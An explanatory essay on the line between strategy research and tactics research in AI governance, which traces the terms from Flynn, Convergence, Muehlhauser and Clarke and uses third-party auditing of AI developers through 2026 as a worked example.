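# Strategy research and tactics research in AI governance

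## Where the distinction came from

In AI governance, strategy research is about which goals are worth pursuing, and tactics research is about plans for achieving a chosen goal. For example, whether leading AI companies should cooperate more closely is a question of strategy, while how they could do so without breaking competition law is a question of tactics.

The distinction in this form comes from Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an introduction for people who knew little about the field. Clarke posted it on 18 January 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The field was small, and he guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. This guess leaves out people with other motives, and Clarke accepted a commenter's point that such people were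 most of the staff at several of the institutions he listed. He was at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that year, judging by his affiliation in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022).

### The basic terms

Clarke defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how AI affects society, and the work of bringing them about, a definition he took from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Longtermist AI governance is the part of this work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term effects. Clarke and Whittlestone meant effects that many future generations would feel, and they followed a convention that "the far future" starts roughly 100 years after the decision in question. For example, AI might make human extinction more or less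 likely, or help a totalitarian regime last for an extremely long time. The ultimate aim of longtermist work is usually to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential, and strategy researchers take that aim as given.

Much of the field's attention goes to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, set out this definition in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Under it, a few narrow systems could qualify without anything like general intelligence. In a worst case, the United States and Russia might use them to automate key parts of nuclear command, and an unintended war might follow. Others define the term more broadly, including Allan Dafoe (2018), whose research agenda *AI Governance*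 used it for AI that brings radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, even if they might fall short of a new industrial revolution.

Clarke arranged the work along a spectrum from foundational to applied, which the example of company cooperation can illustrate. Suppose strategy researchers conclude that closer cooperation is an intermediate goal, meaning one that would make good outcomes from advanced AI more likely if achieved. Tactics researchers then look for a plan to achieve it, perhaps a form of safety agreement that competition authorities could accept. Policy development turns the plan into a recommendation that a government or company could adopt, specifying who should change which rule and in what words. Advocacy is persuading those decision-makers to adopt the policy, and implementation is putting it into practice once adopted. Field-building, which brings people into the field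 or makes those in it more effective, has no clear place on the spectrum. Clarke called the classification a simplification and warned that some work would not fit neatly into one category.

### A gap between strategy and implementation

An earlier division included only one kind of research. In September 2017, Carrick Flynn was managing the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at the University of Oxford, and had been its main recruiter for more than a year. Flynn (2017) wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* for people who wanted to join the field and needed to know how they could contribute.

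Flynn defined AI strategy research as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including its political, economic, military, governance and ethical aspects. AI policy implementation was everything people would have to do to get through that transition safely, including lobbying, communications, allocating funds and the other ordinary work of advancing a policy in government, companies or non-profit organisations. Flynn also described operations work, which keeps the organisations running. Flynn held that most implementation had to wait until strategy research had made more progress.

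Jade Leung, commenting on a draft, noticed a gap between the two. Leung wrote that someone has to study the "policy mechanisms by which strategies are most viably realised" before anyone starts building alliances and negotiating. Flynn's summary mentioned "concrete policy research", but it was not part of the definitions. Flynn agreed that the gap was important and printed the comment in an endnote. Tactics research later filled roughly this gap.

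Flynn's broad definition of "strategy" helps explain the gap. Flynn had adapted it from Dafoe and Muehlhauser, and a year later Dafoe used nearly the same words to define the whole field of AI governance. So in 2017 "AI strategy research" meant nearly all the research in the field, and Leung was in effect asking to divide it. Flynn had called the terms tentative and told readers to feel free to discard them afterwards, and the post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

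### Values, strategy, tactics

Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies strategy for reducing existential risk, introduced the distinction between strategy research and tactics research in June 2019. *A case for strategy research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019) is about existential risk in general, with AI as one source among others. It sorts research into levels by how directly it bears on action, and gives each level a question.

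Values research is the study of what we should value, which makes it roughly the same as ethics. It produces a high-level goal. Someone with longtermist values might arrive at "minimise existential risk", and someone who cares most about animals alive in the near future might arrive at "minimise the aggregate suffering of farm animals". Strategy research is the study of how best to achieve that goal, and it produces a set of strategic goals within a strategic plan. It covers questions such as how to divide resources between different existential risks, given how large and how near each one is. Tactics research is the study of how to execute the plan.

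Their example of the last step starts from a strategic plan's sub-goal of reducing the competitive dynamics around human-level AI. A tactics researcher would take one part of that sub-goal and ask how to foster trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. The answer would help fewer people than an answer to a strategic question, but it would tell them more precisely what to do.

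Two other kinds of research support these three levels. Informing research establishes what the world is like. Improvement research makes other research better, for instance by refining its methods or importing a model from economics. Rozendal and colleagues compared the three levels to a spine and the supporting research to the rest of the body. They suggested that someone who learns of a better method of gene writing needs some strategic understanding to know what to do about it.

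They wrote that the boundary between strategy and tactics is gradual, and that a single project, such as one on how to build prudent national AI policies, can be tactical and also inform strategy. They preferred a broad definition of strategy research, which includes finding out a fact that matters to strategy.

In a footnote, they explained that "AI strategy" means strategy research about existential risk from AI, but advised against the matching phrase "AI tactics research" because it might sound adversarial or military. Clarke still used the phrase, with "longtermist" in front of it.

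### Intermediate goals and strategic clarity

Muehlhauser approached the same problem as a funder. The Open Philanthropy post dates from around the end of 2020, since it refers to Joe Biden as President-Elect. It explained that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. Some goals might prove unattainable, but the bigger problem was that achieving them might do harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe could reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation.

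He called this sign uncertainty, and used a small calculation to show what it costs a funder. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the chance of achieving nothing is only 40%, and the other 20% is a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one for every $50,000. Each unit of expected benefit now costs twice as much, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm. With numbers like these, a funder can reasonably spend money on finding out which goals are good before spending more on reaching them.

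In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (July 2021) wrote that he lacked strategic clarity, meaning a good enough sense of which intermediate goals are worth pursuing to act on them. Rozendal and colleagues had used the phrase two years earlier for the state in which a field knows what to do. Muehlhauser distinguished clarity from consensus, since Open Philanthropy could have enough clarity to put large sums behind a goal while experts still disagreed about it. But he thought the two probably went together, and after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he had found very little agreement on which goals were even net-positive. He took this disagreement as a sign that clarity was missing too.

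### How "high-level goal" changed its meaning

Clarke described his overview as his own synthesis, drawing on forum posts by Dafoe, Muehlhauser and Convergence Analysis. His terms "strategy research" and "tactics research" match Convergence's. Among other things, he took from Dafoe an account of how research comes to have an impact. He did not credit Flynn or Leung, although both Convergence and Muehlhauser had linked to Flynn's post.

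Clarke's definition of strategy research borrows from Muehlhauser, who had written of intermediate goals whose achievement "would clearly increase the odds" of transformative AI turning out well. Clarke kept almost the same sentence but replaced "intermediate goals" with "high-level goals", a phrase Convergence had already used for something else.

Convergence and Clarke use "high-level goal" differently. For Convergence, it means a goal such as "minimise existential risk", which values research supplies and strategy research plans how to reach. For Clarke, strategy research produces the high-level goals, and plans belong to tactics. Convergence would therefore call reducing competitive pressure around advanced AI a sub-goal of a strategic plan, while Clarke would call it a high-level goal. Both would leave it to tactics research to ask how Washington and Beijing might come to trust each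 other, so in a case like this they divide strategy from tactics in almost the same place. Muehlhauser's term "intermediate goal" is safer because readers are unlikely to mistake it for the ultimate aim.

Some of the change is substantive. For Convergence, strategy also includes combining actions into plans, comparing those plans and deciding how much to devote to each risk. A plan that orders several intermediate goals and divides resources between them does not clearly fit Clarke's definitions, because it is broader than tactics but is not itself a goal. Convergence also treats whether to work on AI at all, rather than on engineered pandemics, for example, as a strategic question, while Clarke's strategy research begins after that question has been answered.

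Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, and Clarke later became its Strategy Manager, according to *Sam Clarke*, a profile page at CSER, a Cambridge research centre. But GovAI's own writings divide the field differently from Clarke. Dafoe's 2018 agenda has three clusters of research, which he compared to parts of building a city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel, research on AI politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might cooperate, and research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan. Dafoe's slides, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add policy, the translation of long-term goals into near-term actions, which is about as close as he came to tactics research. These clusters are based on subject matter, so one cluster can hold both of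 Clarke's kinds of research. Under AI politics, for example, Dafoe asked how dangerous an international AI race would be, which bears on what to aim for, and also what routes exist for avoiding one.

Clarke himself later changed these terms. In June 2023, after some months of work with GovAI on the field's need for skilled people, he published two companion posts on the same day. *Aptitudes for AI governance work* (Clarke, 2023) classed the question of which intermediate goals to aim for as "macrostrategy". It used "policy development" for all the work of turning such a goal into concrete proposals, including what he had earlier called tactics research. *Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023) kept versions of the old words. It reported that policy development takes both "high-level strategising" about the net value of different policies and "tactical implementation analysis" of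 what officials or company staff should concretely do, and that employers hoped to find both skills in one person.

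## How the framework sorts research

In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, each stage of the spectrum uses what the previous stage produced. Clarke states what strategy research, tactics research and policy development each pass on to the next stage. The last two rows of this table are inferred from his descriptions of advocacy and implementation.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
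| Strategy research | The ultimate aim, and open questions about how AI will develop and where the danger lies | Intermediate goals |
| Tactics research | An intermediate goal | A plan for achieving it |
| Policy development | A plan | A recommendation ready to put to a government or company |
| Advocacy | A recommendation | A decision to adopt it |
| Implementation | An adopted policy | A change in what officials or companies do |

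Field-building sits outside this sequence because its product is people and their abilities. Fellowships and online courses bring people into the field, while research agendas and easier ways for senior researchers to hire assistants help those already in it get more done. Every stage builds the field to some extent, so Clarke used the label only for work that has no other purpose. For example, a tactics paper that nobody acts on can still give its author expertise, contacts and credibility. Clarke took this point from Dafoe, who distinguished a "product model" of research, in which someone uses the answer, from a "field-building model", in which much of the value is what researchers gain from doing the work.

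### Strategy questions

Most of Clarke's examples of strategy research are questions of fact. They count as strategy because the answers would change which goals are worth pursuing.

One such question is when transformative AI will arrive. If it is coming soon, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising, and if it is very far off, longtermist AI governance should probably get less priority. That last conclusion is about whether to work on AI at all, so it falls slightly outside Clarke's definition. Another question is where the risk comes from. If most of it comes from advanced AI agents with goals their developers never intended, governance should concentrate on influencing whoever builds the first ones. Clarke's last example is how fast AI progresses around the time it becomes transformative. If capabilities jump suddenly, only a few actors' decisions will probably matter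 very much, and most of the value of governance will come from influencing those actors.

Strategy research can be targeted or exploratory. In targeted research, the researcher knows which further question the answer will help with. For example, someone might estimate how much computing power the human brain uses in order to forecast when transformative AI will be developed, which affects the choice of goals. In exploratory research, the researcher expects the answer to be useful but does not know exactly where. Clarke's example is studying China's industrial policy, which would probably help with several strategic questions.

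Clarke warned against confusing the level of a question with its breadth. Level depends on what the answer is for, while breadth is how much the question covers. "How does the performance of deep learning models change as they get bigger?" is a broad question. Asking the same thing only about large language models is narrower but still strategic, because the answer feeds into forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Similarly, a researcher can ask how much existential risk comes from advanced AI in general, or only how much comes from AI agents that seek influence. Clarke thought narrower questions were often the better choice, especially for junior researchers, who have more chance of answering them.

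### Three plans

Tactics research tends to be narrower than strategy research because it starts from a particular goal. Clarke gave three examples of plans, each with the goals it serves.

The first is the Windfall Clause, a tool for sharing the benefits of AI. Under this proposal, AI companies would commit in advance to giving away a large part of any extremely large profits, such as those above a trillion dollars a year, the figure suggested in Dafoe's slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. Clarke listed two goals for it, reducing economic inequality and reducing the incentive to race to develop advanced AI first. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that if such commitments were widespread, developers would benefit from each other's success, and so might have less reason to race.

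That paper is Clarke's next example. It examines how AI developers can make claims that others can check, and it covers institutions, software and hardware, which makes it about as broad as tactics research gets. Clarke listed its goals as mechanisms for demonstrating responsible behaviour, more effective oversight, and less pressure to cut corners for a competitive edge. The first goal is almost the same as the plan, so whether something counts as a goal or a plan depends partly on where one starts.

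The remaining plan is to reconcile competition law with cooperation between AI companies so that they can cooperate more. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that competitors who share their research plans may run into trouble with the competition authorities. They thought companies needed procedures that set out exactly what they could and could not share.

### Outside auditing, stage by stage

A commenter on Clarke's post wanted case studies of ideas that had moved along the whole spectrum, but doubted that any idea in AI governance had done so yet. Outside auditing of AI developers has now come close to doing so.

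The goal in this case is more effective oversight. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote that people outside a company could rarely check what it said about its AI systems. The company had good reasons for not showing them everything, since it held commercial secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse. Third-party auditing was a way around this obstacle, because an independent auditor would get secure access to the private information and judge whether the company's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate.

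They thought auditing could take at least four forms:

- an independent body does it, with government backing to police companies and impose sanctions;
- government agencies do it among themselves;
- private expert organisations do it;
- companies audit themselves and publish some of the results.

The paper did not choose between these options because nobody had yet established how to audit an AI system, and it was unclear who would pay for audits or whether licensing auditors was feasible. It recommended that a coalition of stakeholders create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits. The paper is a good example of tactics research because it identified a means of reaching the goal but left a government or company with little to adopt.

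*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) developed the idea a little further by having the auditor either vouch for a company's claims or release the information in anonymised or aggregated form. The paper adds that auditing avoids several of the problems with competition law, presumably because rivals do not have to share information with each other. This plan also helps with another of Clarke's goals.

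The work moved towards policy development in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), again with Miles Brundage as lead author, set out what an audit of a leading AI company should involve. It proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to a highest level at which they can rule out serious deception. It recommended level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for the most capable AI systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

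The paper also makes eight recommendations about who should do what. For example, governments should require audits when they buy AI systems, and policymakers should set up a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with powers such as withdrawing their accreditation. These are much closer to something an official could act on than the task force of 2020 was. But the paper does not fit neatly into one stage, because its research programme for making levels 3 and 4 possible is still tactics, and it openly advocates auditing as well as describing it.

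In Clarke's account, advocacy includes working out who should make a request, to whom, and when. These choices mattered in September 2026, when companies and officials were considering who should check AI systems. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. Some officials and AI executives saw the existing evaluation groups as too close to the top AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism. METR said it took no funding from the leading AI developers.

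Later that month, six companies signed an accord with the White House. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set deadlines on 3 December. They promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to oversee the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

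This order of events does not show that the 2020 paper caused the agreement. Auditing was already routine in finance and air travel, as Brundage and colleagues said, and officials or executives could have taken the idea from those industries. There were also more immediate pressures in 2026. Curi described companies waiting for legislation that was unlikely to come soon, a White House that preferred self-regulation, and a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, which METR had investigated. Establishing that the research made a difference would require evidence from the people who negotiated the agreement, such as early drafts or their recollections of who suggested auditors.

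The agreement also differs from what the researchers wanted. In 2020 they wanted private auditing to complement government regulation, not replace it. The companies' pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will hire its own auditor, whereas Brundage and colleagues had called for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Clarke considered policy work important in its own right because of details like these, since a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. Implementation has barely begun.

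### Cases near the boundaries

In Clarke's view, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, mostly does tactics research, policy development and advocacy. But he classed its work on mapping the semiconductor supply chain as strategy research. He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that the structure of the supply chain affects which goals are realistic. If only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, then governing AI by controlling access to chips becomes a goal worth considering.

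The same map is useful for tactics, because a government that has decided to restrict another country's access to chips needs to know where in the supply chain to do so. *A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023) keeps Clarke's strategy category but divides most other work by whether it aims to influence industry or government. Its section on government includes the control of computing hardware and describes the Biden administration's restrictions on exports to China as the most influential decision so far. A finding about the supply chain can therefore be strategic for someone choosing a goal and tactical for someone who already has one. It makes more sense to ask which decision a study is meant to inform than which category it belongs to.

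Clarke pointed readers interested in strategy research to a list of open questions, but added in a note that some of them were tactics questions.

Tactics research and policy development differ in how finished the proposal is. Clarke put concrete policies under policy work, including a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, government monitoring of AI development, and norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a government or company could adopt the proposal as it stands. An argument that companies should promise to share extreme profits, with a comparison of ways to do it, is tactics, while a clause drafted for a particular company's board to approve is policy development.

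The Windfall Clause shows how easily people can disagree about how to classify research. Clarke classed it as tactics, but Dafoe's slides put it under policy, as part of a project that also covered whether the clause would be legal, who should receive the money and how to introduce it. Both choices are reasonable, since the project ranged from the basic idea to the practical details.

### Other ways to divide the field

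Clarke offered his classification as one of several. He suggested that one could also sort the work by type of intervention, by where people are based, or by "theories of victory", meaning complete stories about how humanity gets through the transition to advanced AI. Other people have divided the work in ways that show distinctions his spectrum doesn't.

Dafoe's four headings (the technical landscape, politics, ideal governance and policy) better show what kind of knowledge a project needs. Forecasting and safety come under the technical landscape, while public opinion and international security come under politics. A political scientist can find relevant work more easily this way than by deciding between strategy and tactics. Dafoe also has a separate heading, ideal governance, for the question of what good institutions for governing AI would look like. In Clarke's scheme this would presumably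 be part of strategy research, but none of his examples of strategy are about it.

*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review, divides the field into work on problems, options and proposals. Work on problems covers questions such as when advanced AI might arrive, who is likely to build it and which existing laws would apply. Work on options covers who could shape AI, what "levers" they have, and how others could influence whether they use those levers. Work on proposals covers setting priorities and proposing policies. This division therefore splits Clarke's strategy research, placing forecasts under problems and the choice of priorities under proposals.

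This arrangement is useful because it shows who could do what. Maas listed third-party auditing among the things AI companies could arrange together, internal audit teams among the things a single company could do, and auditing schemes among the things other organisations in the industry could provide. Clarke's spectrum has one place for all three. Maas's arrangement also lets researchers collect options before anyone has agreed on a goal. But Maas wrote that strategic clarity also requires theories of how particular actions would lead to better outcomes, in addition to an understanding of the problem and the options.

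Michael Aird's *The x-risk policy pipeline & interventions for improving it* is closest to Clarke's spectrum. It is a diagram of the steps from research to the implementation of good policies on existential risk in general. It adds possible interventions, matched to the steps they would help with, which makes it more useful than the spectrum to someone who suspects that good research is going to waste and wants to know where to step in. Aird allowed himself no more than 30 minutes to draw the diagram, and warned that it makes the process look simpler and more one-way than it is.

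## Whether strategy has to come first

Clarke's spectrum suggests that researchers should settle the goals before anyone works on the plans, because a plan's value depends on the goal it serves. This was close to the standard view in 2017, when Flynn reported a wide consensus among effective altruists that nobody should propose concrete AI policies yet, apart from a few safe recommendations.

### The case for waiting

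Flynn gave two reasons in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. The first was that nobody knew which policies were good. Flynn could not say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI lab, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. Flynn had even heard minimally plausible arguments from thoughtful people that openness might be bad and weaker cybersecurity might be good. The second was that mistakes are difficult to reverse. It is hard to pass the exact opposite of a law that campaigners have just won, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

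Flynn thought only three recommendations to governments were safe: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. A tentative fourth was to fund joint research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage doubted the fourth because a big new project might leak information and politicise the issue. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection. So even people who agreed that arms races were bad did not know how best to avoid one.

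Rozendal and colleagues at Convergence argued more generally in 2019 that people who skip strategy research still act on some strategy, usually one they have never examined, such as trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important. This can do lasting harm. For example, a clumsy approach to the wrong policymakers could make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously. Strategy research is safer because its recommendations are general and far from implementation, which leaves more chances to correct mistakes.

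They did not think it was completely safe. Research on possible catastrophes might give malicious people ideas. It might also exaggerate how uncertain everything is, so that careful people hold back while less careful ones take the lead. This second risk is also the main objection to Flynn's advice.

### Low returns at both ends

Convergence opposed finishing one kind of research before starting the next. In its model, the total value of research at each level (values, strategy and tactics) follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the level above is still unclear and the questions are vague and tangled. It then speeds up, as each good piece of research suggests several new questions and researchers can more easily spot the irrelevant ones. It slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable, and extra effort then does more good at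 the next level down.

Rozendal and colleagues drew from this the rule of thumb to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". They thought that for existential risk this level was strategy. The rule is only about where extra effort should go, and they still wanted some people to work on tactics, partly because some tactical findings would be useful under many strategies and partly because trying out tactics might clear up strategic questions.

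They gave no formula, but a standard S-shaped curve, chosen here only as an illustration, shows a difficulty with using the model. Let x be the research effort so far and V its total value, with

V = 1/(1 + e^−(x−5)).

The value of a little more research is the slope of this curve, V(1 − V), which is about 0.018 at x = 1, 0.25 at x = 5 and 0.018 again at x = 9. A funder who sees strategy research producing little therefore can't tell from this alone whether the work has barely started or is nearly exhausted. One more unit of effort would show which, because it raises the slope to about 0.045 in the early case and lowers it to about 0.007 in the late one.

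Max Daniel, another researcher in the field, commented under Convergence's post that little useful strategy research could be done without tactics research or data, and that effective altruists had already done most of this work for existential risk. Given how much places like the Future of Humanity Institute had invested in it, he would have expected to be able to name more valuable results from the previous five years if more of it were worth doing. He thought the remaining questions were either intractable or required close knowledge of a particular setting. He was more optimistic about modest factual projects, such as interviewing US officials about how they understood AI. He held these views weakly and knew that people he respected disagreed.

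One of the post's authors agreed that strategy research with no tactics or data would not be useful, but thought a small amount of both could support a lot of valuable work. Rozendal thought there was plenty left to do on questions that don't suit academic papers, such as which institutions are needed to reduce existential risk. He also conceded that the post had been wrong to warn against "interacting" with the world before the strategy was clear, because working in government or interviewing officials was fairly safe and the danger was in trying to change things.

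Daniel said Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Convergence has since published *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), which compares broad strategies. Barnett and Scher (2025) named it as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). So Convergence did produce strategy research that others in the field used, although it took five years.

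Other evidence supports Daniel's view. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser wrote that several people, including him, had tried to work out which goals to pursue, and that it wasn't clear they had made much progress. The research he had found most informative was mainly forecasts of AI progress and studies of the semiconductor supply chain, which use a lot of data. This is only one funder's list, though, and it also includes Robin Hanson's much more speculative book *The Age of Em*.

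### What waiting costs

A commenter under Flynn's post, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, argued that if AI strategists did nothing, the result would be "the implementation of less considered policy". Other people would set the policy, and most of them would care less about rigour or human welfare. Being early would also give them influence and make them harder to displace. The commenter added that confidence in any recommendation would probably always be fairly low, so strategists who waited for certainty might wait forever. The commenter also argued that if some mistakes are unavoidable, it is better to make the reversible ones early, when they do less harm.

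If early decisions are hard to undo, as Flynn argued, that is a reason to avoid making a bad one, but also a reason to stop someone else from making a worse one. Which reason matters more depends on whether anyone else is about to act, and in 2017 few governments were. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that when others are about to do something hard to reverse, intervening to limit the damage can be right even if it would have been better if nobody had acted.

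People also learn by acting. Another commenter, with experience of the medical establishment, thought that ten clever outsiders theorising about it would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how governments and companies work, some of it has to come from people who have worked in them. Clarke later made a similar point, that insight also flows back along his spectrum from applied work to strategy. For example, a policy adviser who finds that no official would consider a treaty has learned something about which goals are realistic.

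Michael Aird, who co-led AI governance research at the think tank Rethink Priorities, discussed a danger of acting too readily in *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose ten well-meaning people each consider doing something that would be harmful even if only one of them did it. Most correctly judge it a bad idea, but the most optimistic one goes ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Aird recommended consulting others first, especially people who tend to worry. But he didn't want all the cautious people to step back, since that would leave policy to the incautious.

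### From 2021 to 2023

If strategy has to come first, concrete proposals should have followed greater agreement on goals. But in 2021 Muehlhauser described disagreement even about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower existential risk, and about how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because the number of experienced people who could disagree had grown.

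Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people with relevant knowledge in October and November 2022. Rethink Priorities asked them how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and also asked for their theory of victory, or overall plan. Of the 229, 107 responded.

Their theories of victory varied a lot. Aird described five leading candidates, drawing on the survey and other discussions:

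- an international regime monitors AI development and prevents unsafe work;
- the United States and its allies use their influence to do the same;
- the leading companies put safety first and coordinate among themselves;
- one company builds an AI system that is safe and just capable enough to help end the danger;
- humanity muddles through with many overlapping safeguards.

Respondents agreed more about goals. Aird said that on average they favoured better security and monitoring for very large clusters of AI chips, and more government spending on security features in the chips. They also favoured better coordination between the top companies, greater awareness within those companies of the risks, and reducing the chance of war between great powers. Some of these goals help under several theories of victory. For instance, both the international regime and the American-led one would need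 to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

These results are weaker than they look. Respondents thought every goal on the list could plausibly do significant harm. They were also rating what would happen if Open Philanthropy spent the money, and probably assumed it would do so carefully, so a high score doesn't mean that just anyone should pursue the goal.

In April 2023, Muehlhauser published 12 tentative ideas for US policy. They included licences for developing the most capable AI models, tracking of advanced chips, safety tests with some evaluation by an independent auditor, and a narrow exemption from antitrust law for companies cooperating on safety. This was a big change from 2021, but he cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that as far as he knew none was detailed enough to implement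 immediately.

Muehlhauser didn't say exactly what had changed his mind, but both research and events probably contributed. At least four of the ideas depend on controlling chips or computing power, and two years earlier he had named studies of the chip supply chain among the most useful research. Chip security and monitoring had also done well in the survey his own organisation commissioned. Tactics research already covered auditing and cooperation under competition law in 2020, when there was little agreement on strategy. If everyone had followed Flynn's advice, that work would not have been available when people wanted proposals.

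Events explain the timing better, though they did not settle the disagreements of 2021. Muehlhauser wrote that many people had been asking him for policy ideas after recent advances in AI. One of the people behind the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* commented that ChatGPT and other events since the survey had "majorly changed the landscape" of the work to be done, for example by opening opportunities to influence policy.

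People often agree on what to do next without agreeing on strategy. Someone who hopes for a treaty and someone who trusts the AI companies can both want models tested for dangerous capabilities. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported that 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society overwhelmingly supported many specific safety practices, including such tests and third-party audits.

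### Where agreement stands now

The MIRI agenda of May 2025 shows how much strategy was still open. Barnett and Scher listed about 400 research questions, including which high-level plans for AI governance look promising, and organised most of them around four scenarios. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies leading and governments doing little. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt rival projects. They rated the risks of each as follows:

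| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI's ratings depend heavily on its belief that companies are on course to build AI systems that nobody can control. Someone who finds that less likely would rate the other three scenarios more favourably. But Barnett and Scher argued that even people who doubt this should want an off switch, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI would help against terrorism and other dangers. They admitted that an off switch would be difficult to build and was not a complete strategy.

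The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, has also found it hard to recommend policies. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog, Marsh was entirely comfortable with only three specific policies: a temporary committee of both houses of Congress to investigate the possibility of very rapid AI progress, a register of AI chips, and a plan for converting data centres so that they could run approved AI models but not train new ones. The post was not an official position, though most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with it.

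Marsh could not say whether measures that strengthen the United States against China, such as export controls on chips, do good or harm. A stronger American position gives China more reason to make a deal, but it also makes racing more attractive to the United States. If China is the reluctant side, the measures may help persuade it to negotiate. If both countries already want a deal about equally, making the race safer for the United States could leave fewer terms that both would accept. Muehlhauser was troubled in 2020 by the same uncertainty about whether a measure does good or harm.

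The old question about the speed of AI progress came up again in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". People can support developing the ability to slow down without agreeing on whether or when to use it. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story published by ABC11, presented the statement as a request for the slowdown itself.

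Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with this kind of disagreement in mind. They wrote that the AI policy community "lacks a consensus strategy" for managing the risks of rapid progress, and they were themselves unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides. So they looked for measures that would be cheap or useful even if AI research never became fully automated. The measures also had to target only work that could lead to serious, irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator likely to be misused.

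One recommendation is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Another is to form a consortium that would develop ways for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are used. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. Without these checks, a country that limited its AI development could not be sure that its rivals were doing the same.

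MIRI, Marsh and the Institute for Progress disagree about what should eventually happen, but all want governments to be better informed and better able to verify an agreement. That is progress since Flynn's list of three or four recommendations, and nobody had to settle the larger strategy first.

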